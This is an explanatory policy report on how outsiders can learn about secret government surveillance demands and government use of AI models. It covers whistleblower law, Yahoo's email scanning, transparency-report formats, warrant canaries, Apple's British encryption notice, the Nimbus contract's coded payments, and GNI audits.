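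The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they wish. The EU's general protection for whistleblowers was due to cover these reports from 2 August 2026. Until then, people using the tool had to rely mainly on anonymity and any other laws that applied to them.

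The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their acceptable-use policies, but a customer who breaches such a policy does not in itself breach the Act. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover most of the uses in dispute at the Pentagon. A report about a police force would have better prospects, because some company limits overlap with the Act's own bans, such as its ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images.

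A broader federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would prohibit retaliation against people who report "AI security vulnerabilities" or "AI violations". MeriTalk lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and two members of the House planned a companion bill. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Those who faced retaliation could win back their jobs and receive double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

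One purpose of the bill is to counter the severance and non-disclosure agreements that AI companies have allegedly used to keep staff quiet. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have endorsed it. But the Senate referred the bill to a committee on 15 May 2025 and had taken no further action by June 2026.

The bill would protect independent contractors as well as employees, and unlike SB 53, it would not be restricted to people in safety roles. It defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An engineer who saw a provider ignore a model's unreliable targeting could probably rely on the second part. An engineer who saw surveillance that was lawful but broke the provider's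 usage limits would have a weaker case, since the main harm is to privacy, which the definition does not mention.

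## Yahoo's email scanning and company transparency reports

Outsiders also learned about Yahoo's search of its customers' email mainly from former employees. In 2015 the company built software that searched all incoming mail for something US intelligence officials wanted. Yahoo published transparency reports, but nobody could have learned about the search from them.

### A program that looked like a break-in

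On 4 October 2016, Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail Users* reported that Yahoo's legal team had received a classified demand. The chief executive, Marissa Mayer, decided to comply, partly because she and other executives expected to lose in court. She and the general counsel, Ron Bell, had the company's email engineers write a program that copied every message containing a certain string of characters and stored the copies for officials to retrieve remotely. Reuters relied on two former employees and a third person, and could not establish what Yahoo had handed over, if anything.

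Mayer and Bell did not tell Yahoo's security team about the scanning program. The team found it in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the head of information security, resigned when he learned that Mayer had approved it. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. If an outsider had asked Stamos in the weeks before the discovery whether anyone was searching customers' email, he would probably have said no and believed it.

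Yahoo at first said only that it was "a law abiding company". A day later it called the article "misleading" and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute noticed the present tense and asked whether the scanning had existed in 2015. Yahoo's denial was evasive, but the law had left it few better options. On 19 October Bell asked the Director of National Intelligence to declassify the order. According to the law firm King & Spalding, Bell argued that Yahoo could not answer its critics because it could not legally admit that any order existed.

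### What the order required

*Yahoo Said to Have Aided U.S. Email Surveillance by Adapting Spam Filter* (The New York Times, 2016) reports a milder account from a government official. According to the official, investigators knew that members of a state-sponsored terrorist group were using Yahoo's email, but not which accounts. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found probable cause to believe that only a foreign power used a particular digital "signature", and issued an order covering it. The official said that Yahoo had adapted its existing filters for spam, malware and child abuse images, and that the collection had since ended.

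Reuters' *U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court's Order on Yahoo Email Search* (2016) reports that former employees disputed the Times' account of the filters. They said that the image filters could not search text and that many employees could see how the spam filters worked. According to them, the new program was attached to the core of the mail servers' operating system, where it was hard to find and interpret. This version better explains the security team's alarm, since the team is unlikely to have mistaken a change to the spam filter for a break-in. The Times may well have been right about the law, because the official is probably the better source on the order itself, which few engineers would have seen.

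The legal basis for the scan was uncertain at first. emptywheel's *The Yahoo Scan* (2016) considered two competing explanations, an individual court order and a directive under Section 702 of FISA. For an individual order, a judge approves the particular target. Under Section 702, the court approves general procedures, and officials then direct companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. If the Times's source was right, a judge had approved the signature, but the search still covered every user's mail. Lawyers asked whether the court had expanded the meaning of a "facility" used by a foreign power, traditionally one phone number or email account, to cover Yahoo's whole network.

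Reuters' *Yahoo Email Scanning For U.S. Spy Agency Shows Push to Recast Privacy* (2016) described the theory behind such searches. Officials wanted courts to ask whether a search was reasonable overall, and argued that scanning everybody's data does no unreasonable harm unless a person looks at the results. Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, compared this to checking email for viruses. An official who accepts this theory might also think that a language model can read millions of private messages without a warrant, as long as analysts see only a few.

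In June 2015 Congress passed an act requiring the government to review for release any decision in which the secret court interpreted the law in a significant way. Senator Ron Wyden and EFF argued that the act covered the Yahoo order, though the Times reported that the order seemed to predate it by several months. The act lets the Director of National Intelligence withhold a decision and publish a summary instead. The public was relying on anonymous sources for the terms of the order, which had affected hundreds of millions of accounts.

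### The earlier challenge and PRISM

Yahoo had fought the government before, when it refused in 2007 to comply with warrantless demands for the emails of foreigners abroad whom the FBI and NSA had targeted. It lost in the secret surveillance court and on appeal, and cooperated after the government threatened it with a huge fine. The appeals court published its opinion with heavy redactions, including Yahoo's name, so readers could see that a company had resisted but not which one.

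In June 2013 Snowden's documents revealed PRISM, an NSA programme that collects targets' messages from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Apple and Facebook. Yahoo then asked the court to publish its old case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B* records that the government agreed to let the company reveal its name. In September 2014 Yahoo secured the release of about 1,500 pages from the case. Its lawyers wrote in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that officials had first told them to expect to wait 25 years.

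The PRISM leaks also changed what companies could publish. Until 2014 the government treated even the number of national-security demands a company received as classified. After the leaks, several companies wanted to release figures to correct what they saw as false reports about how closely they worked with the NSA. Some sued, and the government agreed to let companies publish limited statistics. Congress wrote that permission into law in 2015.

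### How companies count demands

A transparency report starts as a log of the legal demands a company receives. At Apple, a central team records each demand and the legal team checks whether it is valid. Apple counts a demand once whether it complies or refuses, and counts an amended demand as a new one. If a demand identifies one customer by name, phone number and Apple ID, Apple counts one account. The published totals therefore depend on each company's counting rules, which makes companies hard to compare.

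Transparency reports can also contain mistakes. In January 2021, Google corrected four years of reported counts of accounts affected by FISA demands. Outsiders would have had little chance of spotting the errors, which is one argument for independent checks.

Under the U.S. Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2019), companies can report national-security demands in four formats. The formats cover FISA orders and national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand basic subscriber details without a judge's approval. "Content" means what a message says, and "non-content" means details such as who sent it.

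| Frequency | Categories | Width of bands | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | Letters, content orders and non-content orders, with targets of non-content orders split by legal authority | 1,000 | About six months for FISA figures |
| Twice a year | Letters, content orders and non-content orders | 500 | About six months for FISA figures |
| Twice a year | All demands combined | 250 | None |
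| Once a year | All demands combined | 100 | One year |

Under the first two formats, a company must also wait 540 days before counting the first FISA order for a new product. The lowest band always starts at zero, so "0–499" can mean any number of orders from none to 499. Companies that have never received an order have sometimes tried to say so through warrant canaries.

Twitter wanted to publish more, and in April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report with exact numbers and a breakdown by type of demand. The FBI blacked out part of it. Twitter sued, arguing that the redactions violated its right to free speech. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in March 2023 after reading classified evidence. According to *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, 2024), the judges accepted that more detailed figures would show adversaries "what communication channels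 to avoid and which to use". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 January 2024.

The government's concern is reasonable, especially for small companies. If a messaging service with a few thousand users published an exact count of zero, a spy could choose that service to avoid surveillance. The concern is weaker for a service with a billion users, because an exact total would reveal little about any one of them.

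### One order, every mailbox

Even if Twitter had won, its exact figures would not have revealed a search like Yahoo's. Suppose an email company receives 20 orders in six months, each for one person's account. In the next six months it receives 20 more, plus one order to search 300 million mailboxes for a single signature. Its count rises from 20 to 21, as it would if the extra order had covered one more person's account. If the company reports in bands of 500, it publishes "0–499" both times.

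Companies also publish the number of "customer selectors targeted", but this may not show the scale of a search like Yahoo's either. The signature Yahoo searched for was arguably one selector, which would again add one to the total. Congress did not define the term, and companies interpret it differently. Apple counts the accounts for which it provided data. By that method, if the signature turned up in 40 of the 300 million mailboxes, the search would add 40. The number of accounts searched would show the scale, but the law does not require companies to publish it, and none of the four formats includes it.

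*Yahoo scanned users' email for U.S. intelligence agencies* (2016), a press report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted, accused Yahoo of leaving the scan out of its transparency report. But Yahoo could have correctly included the order in the report's totals without any reader noticing.

The number of accounts affected is still worth publishing, because it shows how many accounts a few ordinary orders can cover. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* lists 0–499 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. Even if Microsoft received 499 orders, the average would be at least 67 accounts per order.

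### Demands for push-notification data

A transparency report can also omit a whole category of government demands. When an app sends an alert to a phone, the alert usually passes through Apple's or Google's servers. The companies give each app on each phone a code, called a push token, to route alerts to the right device. Investigators who have a token from a messaging app can ask Apple or Google who owns the phone, even if the app's maker knows only a username.

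In December 2023 Wyden revealed in an open letter that governments had been secretly demanding notification data. Apple said that the federal government had barred it from sharing any information about the demands, and that it would start reporting them now that the method was public. Google said that its published totals already included them. Apple's earlier reports had therefore omitted these demands, and readers of Google's reports could not tell that some of the demands counted there concerned notifications.

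Apple's latest report, for July to December 2025, has separate tables for push-token demands. It also has a table for demands for data on everyone near a certain place at a certain time, although Apple says it has no such data. A separate category is useful even when there is nothing to report, because without one, readers can't tell whether a company received no demands or left them out. Readers would have the same problem if an AI company reported no "suspended accounts" among its government customers without saying whether it counted classified networks.

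### What AI companies publish about governments

The major AI providers' reports cover what governments demand from them, but say almost nothing about what governments buy.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 demands for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 224, 75 and 10 in the previous six months. For national-security demands, OpenAI uses the format without a delay, and it reported 0–249 for the second half of 2025. Anthropic received 20 non-content demands and two for content in the same six months. For national-security demands, it accepts a year's delay in exchange for a narrower band, and it reported 0–99 for 2024. None of these figures covers the agencies that use ChatGPT or Claude as customers.

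Google's *US national security requests* also covers only government demands for user data. In 2020, Google began including demands for its business cloud customers' data, but the report doesn't cover how those customers use Google's products.

Government customers appear in Microsoft's report only as possible targets of demands for data. Microsoft counts public agencies among its "enterprise" customers, and it received 190 law-enforcement demands for these customers' data in the second half of 2025. It says it handed over no Azure content belonging to any commercial, public-sector or educational customer. Microsoft cut off services to Unit 8200 during the same six months, but the report has no category for such a cutoff, because Unit 8200 had not demanded data.

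Anthropic comes closer to reporting on its usage limits. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). These figures show that Anthropic detects and responds to violations on its ordinary services, and the reversals are a useful sign of how often it makes mistakes. But Anthropic does not report government customers separately, so readers can't tell whether any of the banned accounts belonged to an agency.

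AI companies also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have stopped. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), one OpenAI report described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who wanted help discrediting Japan's prime minister. OpenAI is evidently willing to name a government in connection with misuse, but a similar case about the Pentagon would be much harder to publish, because the Pentagon is a paying customer and can classify the evidence.

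### A report on usage limits

A more useful report would count what the provider does to enforce its limits on government customers. Six entries would cover most of this: deployments by type, the share of use that is monitored, flags, human reviews, suspensions and exceptions. On a classified contract, the government decides what the provider may release, so the table gives a suggested form of each entry that would reveal little about particular missions.

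| Entry | What a provider could publish about classified work | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments by type | The number on government clouds, classified networks and air-gapped networks | One deployment may serve ten people or a whole army |
| Share monitored | The percentage of use whose records someone can review, and who that is | "Monitored" may mean only that a computer stores a score |
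| Flags | A rate per million requests, a year late | The rate depends on the classifier's sensitivity as well as on users' conduct |
| Reviews | The percentage of flags that a person examined | Reviewers may lack the context to recognise a violation |
| Suspensions | Whether there was at least one, after a delay | "None" may mean good conduct, poor detection or reluctance to act |
| Exceptions | The limit or safeguard concerned, and the share of use affected | A provider that loosens its policy no longer needs to grant exceptions |

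The share of use that the provider monitors is probably the most valuable entry and among the least sensitive, because it describes the provider's arrangements and not what analysts ask the model. If Anthropic had reported that its staff could review none of the military's use of Claude Gov, outsiders would have learned this without a lawsuit and a sworn declaration. A government might object that the figure would tell a rogue analyst that the provider isn't watching. But an analyst with access to a classified network may already know that, and the agency could still do its own monitoring.

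Readers need to know both how many requests a provider flagged and how many of those flags its staff reviewed. Suppose an agency sends 10 million requests in six months, and the classifier wrongly flags one in every thousand. The provider records 10,000 flags even if nobody has broken a limit. If its staff then review 200 of them and find no violations, it can truthfully report "10,000 flags and no confirmed violations". That sounds thorough, but staff reviewed only 2 percent of the flags. Neither the flag count nor the review count measures how many violations the classifier missed. To measure that, the provider would have to send test requests that break the limits and publish the share the classifier caught.

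Suspensions are the hardest entry to publish. The bands used for surveillance orders would be useless here, because a provider may have only a few dozen government deployments, and "0–99" would cover any number of suspensions from none to all of them. Reporting "at least one" would be much more informative to outsiders. But if only one or two agencies use the provider's classified service, it might also reveal which of them had lost access, perhaps during an operation. Delaying publication by a year or two would reduce that risk but leave the public uninformed in the meantime.

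A simple count of exceptions would repeat the problem in Yahoo's case, because letting one research office turn off a filter and letting the entire army turn it off would each count as one. The provider should therefore report how much use each exception affects. It should also report changes to the limits, because a company that signs a clause allowing any lawful use could still report that it granted no exceptions.

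The U.S. government already publishes some figures about secret work. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Director of National Intelligence must publish each year the number of surveillance orders, the estimated number of their targets, and the number of search terms about known Americans that officials used to retrieve messages collected under Section 702. The FBI must also tell congressional committees each year what disciplinary action it took over searches that broke the rules. These figures cover whole agencies, so they reveal less than a figure for a single contract might. But they show that the government can count sensitive activity, and even breaches of its own rules, without describing individual operations.

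A provider could start by voluntarily reporting on its unclassified customers, which requires less permission. But a company with poor results would have little reason to volunteer, and each company would choose the definitions that suited it. The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses a similar problem by requiring online platforms to report in a standard format. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* accompanies a set of figures in that format. Congress could require standard reports from AI companies that sell to federal agencies, with fixed definitions for terms such as "monitored" and "exception".

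Such a law would still not cover the situation Yahoo faced. If a provider were forced to make an exception and placed under a gag order, it would have to omit the exception from its report, and the published total would look complete.

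## Warrant canaries and coded signals

A warrant canary is a company's regular statement that it has received no secret government demands. If a demand arrives with a gag order, the company can't disclose it but may be able to stop publishing the statement, leaving readers to infer why. Some American libraries used signs this way in 2002, when the Patriot Act raised the prospect of secret demands for borrowing records. The cloud storage company rsync.net published the first commercial canary in 2006.

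### Can a government compel a lie?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power both to silence people and to make them speak. EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* cites a ruling that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their licence plates. Courts have sometimes let the government require true statements, such as health warnings on cigarette packets, but EFF knew of no court that had upheld a compelled falsehood. On this theory, a judge might let the government forbid a company to announce an order, but not let it force the company to keep publishing "we have received no orders" after receiving one.

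Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, argued that courts should apply their most demanding test to a compelled canary, which would require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn restriction. The government already lets companies report secret orders in broad bands, so a judge might ask why the company couldn't report a band instead of keeping its canary. The government could answer that a change from "none" to "0–249" would reveal that the company had received its first order, which is what the government wants to hide.

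Courts have barely tested the legality of these signals. In 2014 EFF said that no court had yet upheld a canary. It advised companies to publish each report a few months after the period it covers, so that a company that received an order would have time to ask a judge for permission to drop the statement and get a ruling. Just Security explained that Twitter's October 2014 lawsuit asked a court to affirm its right to publish a canary. The Ninth Circuit eventually ruled for the government, but its ruling concerned detailed figures and left open whether officials can make a company keep a false statement in place. The court's concern about helping adversaries avoid surveillance would apply to canaries too.

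Some technologists never trusted warrant canaries. Moxie Marlinspike, a security researcher, wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had spoken to expected a company that removed its canary to face the same consequences as one that announced the secret order. Bruce Schneier, another security expert, could imagine a secret warrant that also banned the company from triggering its canary. In 2015, Australia made it illegal to disclose the "existence or non-existence" of certain warrants for journalists' data, so a company there can't lawfully publish a canary about those warrants.

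### Apple, Reddit and Canary Watch

In November 2013, Apple's transparency report included the sentence "Apple has never received an order under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act", the provision behind the bulk collection of phone records. The following September, journalists noticed that the sentence was missing from Apple's two most recent reports, and some readers concluded that an order had arrived. Wexler thought this was probably a false alarm caused by Apple's switch to reporting orders in the government's bands. A company that reports all its orders in one band can't easily add that it received no orders of one type.

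The transparency report Reddit published in spring 2016 no longer included its warrant canary. EFF attributed a roughly tenfold rise in searches for "warrant canary" largely to news of the removal. Readers had reason to suspect a secret order, but they could not tell from the missing statement what kind of order it was or how many users it affected.

Other cases were clearer. Pinterest had published "National Security: 0" every quarter since 2013, but in 2015 it switched to half-yearly reports of "0–249". EFF took this as a strong sign that Pinterest had received a demand, since a company with nothing to report could have kept reporting zero. The email collective Riseup let its canary expire in 2016 because it had received sealed warrants. It later published a new canary that left out the earlier statement that Riseup was not under a gag order.

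EFF and four partners, including the Freedom of the Press Foundation and NYU's law school, set up Canary Watch in 2015 to track changes to warrant canaries. It began with 11 canaries and had almost 70 when it closed in May 2016. The partners said the project had met its goals and that internet users could now do the monitoring themselves, as the reaction to Reddit's report had shown. EFF added that nobody had ordered them to shut it down.

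The notice also listed practical problems with running the project. Companies updated their canaries days or weeks late, moved them to new addresses, or changed the wording slightly for no stated reason. Some statements vanished and came back unchanged. One company might publish a daily text file and another a yearly image, so software could not easily check them all. These problems caused a series of false alarms. EFF concluded that readers could not be certain what a changed canary meant while the gag orders remained in force.

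### What a missing statement is worth

How much a reader can infer from a missing canary depends on how often canaries disappear for innocent reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 5 percent chance of receiving a secret order in a given period. The canary has a 70 percent chance of disappearing if the company receives an order, and a 5 percent chance of disappearing otherwise because someone forgets to renew it.

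The canary then disappears because of an order in 3.5 percent of cases (0.05 × 0.70) and by accident in 4.75 percent (0.95 × 0.05). A reader who sees it vanish should raise the probability of an order from 5 percent to about 42 percent (3.5 ÷ 8.25), though an accidental lapse is still slightly more likely. If the canary stays up, the probability of an order falls to about 1.6 percent.

| Situation | Chance it vanishes if there is an order | Chance it vanishes if there is none | Probability of an order after it vanishes | Probability of an order if it stays |
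|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful upkeep | 70% | 5% | 42% | 1.6% |
| Careless upkeep | 70% | 30% | 11% | 2.2% |
| Company keeps the statement up regardless | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Careless upkeep mainly makes a canary's disappearance less reliable as a warning. With 70 canaries, about as many as Canary Watch followed, the figures for careful upkeep imply two or three disappearances caused by orders and about three accidental ones per period. If companies forget to update their canaries 30 percent of the time, accidental disappearances rise to about 20, while the number caused by orders stays the same. In the last row, a court may have forced the company to leave the statement up, or its lawyers may have decided that removing it was too risky, and in either case readers learn nothing.

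A company can strengthen the signal by saying beforehand what a lapse will mean. First Look Media, the parent company of The Intercept, announced that it would not renew its canary if it received an order it was forbidden to disclose. It also released free software to make canaries easier to maintain, according to The Intercept's *First Look Media Publishes Warrant Canary, Releases AutoCanary* (2015). The storage company SpiderOak required three people in different places to sign each update, so that no single government could easily force a false one, but any one of the three can cause a false alarm by forgetting to sign. A later attempt to standardise and automate canaries did not go ahead as planned, according to *Canarytail*, the project page of its funder, NLnet.

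### Apple's encryption dispute in Britain

In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. This security feature keeps the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't decrypt that data even when it receives a lawful demand. Without mentioning any government order, Apple wrote that it could "no longer offer" the feature, that it was "deeply disappointed", and that it had never built a backdoor into its products and never would.

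British law explains the omission. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance warrants. The company may not reveal the notice without permission (Keenan and Basri 2026, *The Ticker Tape*).

Wexler had anticipated this kind of signal in 2014. She wrote that if Apple suddenly withdrew its claims about iPhone encryption, users might deduce that a government had forced it to breach its own security. She cited the earlier case of Lavabit, an encrypted email service whose founder shut it down after receiving secret orders. He hinted at the reason in a public message, and journalists soon guessed it.

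Withdrawing a product is a more reliable signal than dropping a sentence, because a company is unlikely to do it by accident. If the chance of an innocent withdrawal were 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, with the other invented numbers unchanged, a withdrawal would raise the probability of an order to about 88 percent. Outsiders in this case also had a Washington Post report of the order from two weeks earlier. But the withdrawal left new British users without the product's protection.

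The government refused to confirm or deny that the notice existed. Keenan and Basri point out that this policy works only if officials apply it consistently. If they denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, people could infer from their silence that a report was true. The policy therefore guards against the same kind of inference that a canary relies on.

Apple challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. The government at first wanted to hide the existence of the case, but in April 2025 the tribunal allowed publication of Apple's name and the subject of the claim. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the government had issued a new order in September. The first order reportedly covered users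 worldwide, and the second was believed to cover only Britain, according to anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's original claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even confirming the notice existed would damage national security. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it. The judges also inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind some of the press reports. The government said it had investigated and found no official source, but *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026)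 notes that it gave no details of the investigation. The government also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had caused harm.

Keenan and Basri call this the first time a British court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes. Schneier (2026), in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*, wrote that Apple had withdrawn the feature because of the order. Readers who had guessed this from the 2025 announcement were therefore right, but they waited 21 months for confirmation.

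The government has a serious argument for holding the power, but that argument is not a reason to hide from the public that it has used it. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that a judge can authorise access to a suspect's home or car and that the online world should be no different. The spokesperson said such decisions should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer, told the same publication that a notice capable of removing encryption from millions of people is unlike a live operation and does not need the same secrecy.

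The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and both sides expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The notice's text is still secret. In late November, new British users still could not turn the feature on, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

The feature stayed unavailable after February 2025, both when Britain reportedly withdrew the first notice and when it issued another, so somebody watching only Apple's settings would have missed both events. Outsiders also can't tell whether removing the feature satisfied the government. Martin thinks Apple appears to have complied in effect, but nobody can check this without seeing the notice.

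Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal in a letter that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The judges quote the letter in their ruling (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

### Coded payments in the Nimbus contract

A government that buys cloud services may want its own canary, because another country could secretly order the provider to hand over that government's data. Israel reportedly arranged one in Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract it signed with Google and Amazon in 2021. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call described it in October 2025, based on leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a final version of the contract.

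According to the account republished by The Wire, the companies must pay Israel if they hand over its data under an order that forbids them to say so. The amount in shekels is the foreign country's telephone code followed by enough zeros to make four digits. A disclosure to the United States, whose code is 1, would cost 1,000 shekels, and one to Italy, code 39, would cost 3,900. If the gag order prohibits even this signal, the company pays 100,000 shekels, about $30,000, so Israel learns that a disclosure has occurred but not to which country. Payment is due within 24 hours of the data transfer.

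The coded payment is a better signal than most canaries because a company would not pay a government exactly 3,900 shekels by mistake, and the code identifies the country. But it is harder to defend in law. A company that drops its canary can argue that it merely declined to lie, an argument that is harder to make after deliberately sending a payment to pass on the secret. Several lawyers told The Guardian that the method might comply with the letter of a gag order but not its spirit. According to the Israeli documents, the companies might have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking American law.

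Both companies deny acting illegally. Google called the suggestion that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had no "processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations". Israel's Finance Ministry said the claim that it makes companies break the law is baseless. In a fuller reply, quoted in Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*, it accused the reporters of relying on interested parties. Neither company said whether it had ever sent a coded payment, and Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The denials could be true even if the clause exists, provided nobody has used it.

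The leaked terms also reportedly bar Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaches their terms of service, and impose financial penalties if they try. Israel may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Israeli officials feared that pressure from employees, shareholders or foreign courts would lead a supplier to cut them off. Microsoft's later action against Unit 8200 showed that this fear was reasonable from their point of view.

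If the reports are accurate, the contract gives the customer, but not the public, a warning about secret demands. Google has said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. An outsider who relied on that statement would not have known that the contract reportedly overrides both.

### A canary for AI monitoring

An AI company could publish its own warrant canary, a dated statement such as "we monitor all government deployments of our models". If it later supplied a model to a network where it could not monitor use, it would stop publishing the statement. Outsiders would learn only whether the company monitors all its government deployments, but this is hard to find out in any other way without a lawsuit.

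Outsiders would probably start with more suspicion than in the case of secret orders. If they saw a 50 percent chance that a company with military customers had at least one unmonitored deployment, the disappearance of a carefully maintained statement, as in the first row of the table, would raise that to about 93 percent. If the statement stayed up, the probability would still be 24 percent, so its presence would offer limited reassurance.

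Loose wording could keep the statement technically true even when the provider can't review how its model is used. Anthropic's monitor on Claude Gov records risk scores that the company can't read, but a broad reading of "monitoring" might include that. The word "deployment" might leave out copies that a partner runs, and "our" might cover checks by a cloud host that never shares its findings. In a stricter version, the provider would state that its own staff can review flagged requests from every government customer, including those who reach the model through another company. But a brief technical fault could make this statement false, so the provider would need to specify in advance how long an interruption must last to count.

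The argument against compelled lies applies to a government using its legal powers, so it may not help a company that has voluntarily signed a confidentiality agreement. A customer could insist on approving every public statement the provider makes about the contract, including any decision to remove an old one. The provider could avoid this by publishing the canary before it negotiates and reserving the right to withdraw it. A government that objected would at least have to ask for a change, though outsiders might never hear about the request.

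If the existence of a deployment is classified, withdrawing the canary could itself disclose a secret. Employees with security clearances would take a serious personal risk by relying on the untested theory that silence is not disclosure. The company might also publish a false canary in good faith. Yahoo's head of security did not know about the email scan for weeks, and an executive without clearance might know just as little about a classified contract. The person who signs the canary therefore needs access to all the company's government work, which also makes that person the most exposed to prosecution.

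A provider that cannot see how government customers use its models can still honestly state what access it has. But while Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, it could not truthfully have published a canary saying that it monitored every government deployment. Outsiders would have noticed the canary's absence only if Anthropic's competitors had published one.

A statement about customers' conduct, such as "we know of no violations", would be much less useful from a provider that cannot see what its customers do. Amazon says it has no visibility into its customers' workloads, so it could truthfully publish that statement every six months throughout the Nimbus contract, even if violations occurred.

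## Audits by the Global Network Initiative and Italy's parliament

Transparency reports and warrant canaries contain only what a company chooses to disclose. In an audit, an outsider inspects the records, so the audit's value depends on which records the auditor could see and who could have withheld or altered them beforehand. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a voluntary body, sends assessors into technology companies to review how they handle government demands. In 2025 COPASIR, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, searched the logs of a spyware system whose maker had barred its government customers from targeting journalists. COPASIR had much better access than GNI's assessors, but its report still left the hacking of a journalist's phone unexplained.

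### How GNI assesses its members

Companies, civil society groups, investors and academics launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008. Member companies promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or order them to remove content. An outside assessor reviews each company every two to three years. According to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, 15 companies were due for review in the current round, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Verizon, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

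The assessments examine what governments demand from companies and mostly leave aside how governments use the products they buy. Among the companies GNI covers, makers of network equipment are the most similar to AI providers. They seldom receive demands for data, so GNI encourages them to show how they vet customers, especially governments, before a sale. An AI company could likewise document its decision to supply an army, but an assessor could not learn from that record how the army later used the model.

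Under the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), a company picks its assessor from a pool that GNI has accredited and agrees the price with it directly, much as Microsoft hired Covington. To limit conflicts of interest, assessors must follow a gifts policy, and for 12 months after an assessment they may not take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. But assessments are at least two years apart, so a company can still hire the same firm for the next one, and an assessor who wants that work has some reason to be lenient.

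In each assessment, the assessor reviews the company's policies and procedures, then examines about eight cases to see whether staff followed them. GNI's non-company members suggest cases, but the company and the assessor make the final choice, and the assessor must explain why any suggestion was left out. The company may write the first draft of most of the report, including the case studies. The assessor then checks the draft against documents and interviews.

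Companies can withhold material from assessors for reasons including legal bans on disclosure, lawyer-client privilege, users' privacy, competition and "contractual commitments". The last exception would matter a great deal for military AI, because a confidentiality clause in a Pentagon contract could keep the contract out of the assessment. GNI has a good safeguard, which is that assessors must state whether they had enough access to do the job and comment on any withheld information that materially affected their work.

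The company also gets two chances to correct the report and remove confidential information before it goes to GNI's accountability committee. GNI's board then decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to follow the principles and improving over time. The public sees the verdict and a summary, but not the assessor's report. In the summary, GNI combines the cases and makes most of them anonymous.

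An audit by the Global Network Initiative (GNI) can give outsiders reasonable evidence that a company has a process for handling government demands, with trained staff and a senior person in charge. Outsiders can't learn from it how often the process fails. GNI selects cases partly for their difficulty, so they are not a representative sample, and it acknowledges that its board cannot determine whether a company acted properly on each of the thousands of requests the company receives every year.

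### EFF's resignation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation left the Global Network Initiative in October 2013, four months after the first Snowden disclosures. It no longer believed that audits of companies, even independent ones, could uncover what governments were secretly making the companies do, and it did not want to endorse a process that might miss serious compromises. It accepted that many member companies disliked the secrecy and wanted permission to publish more.

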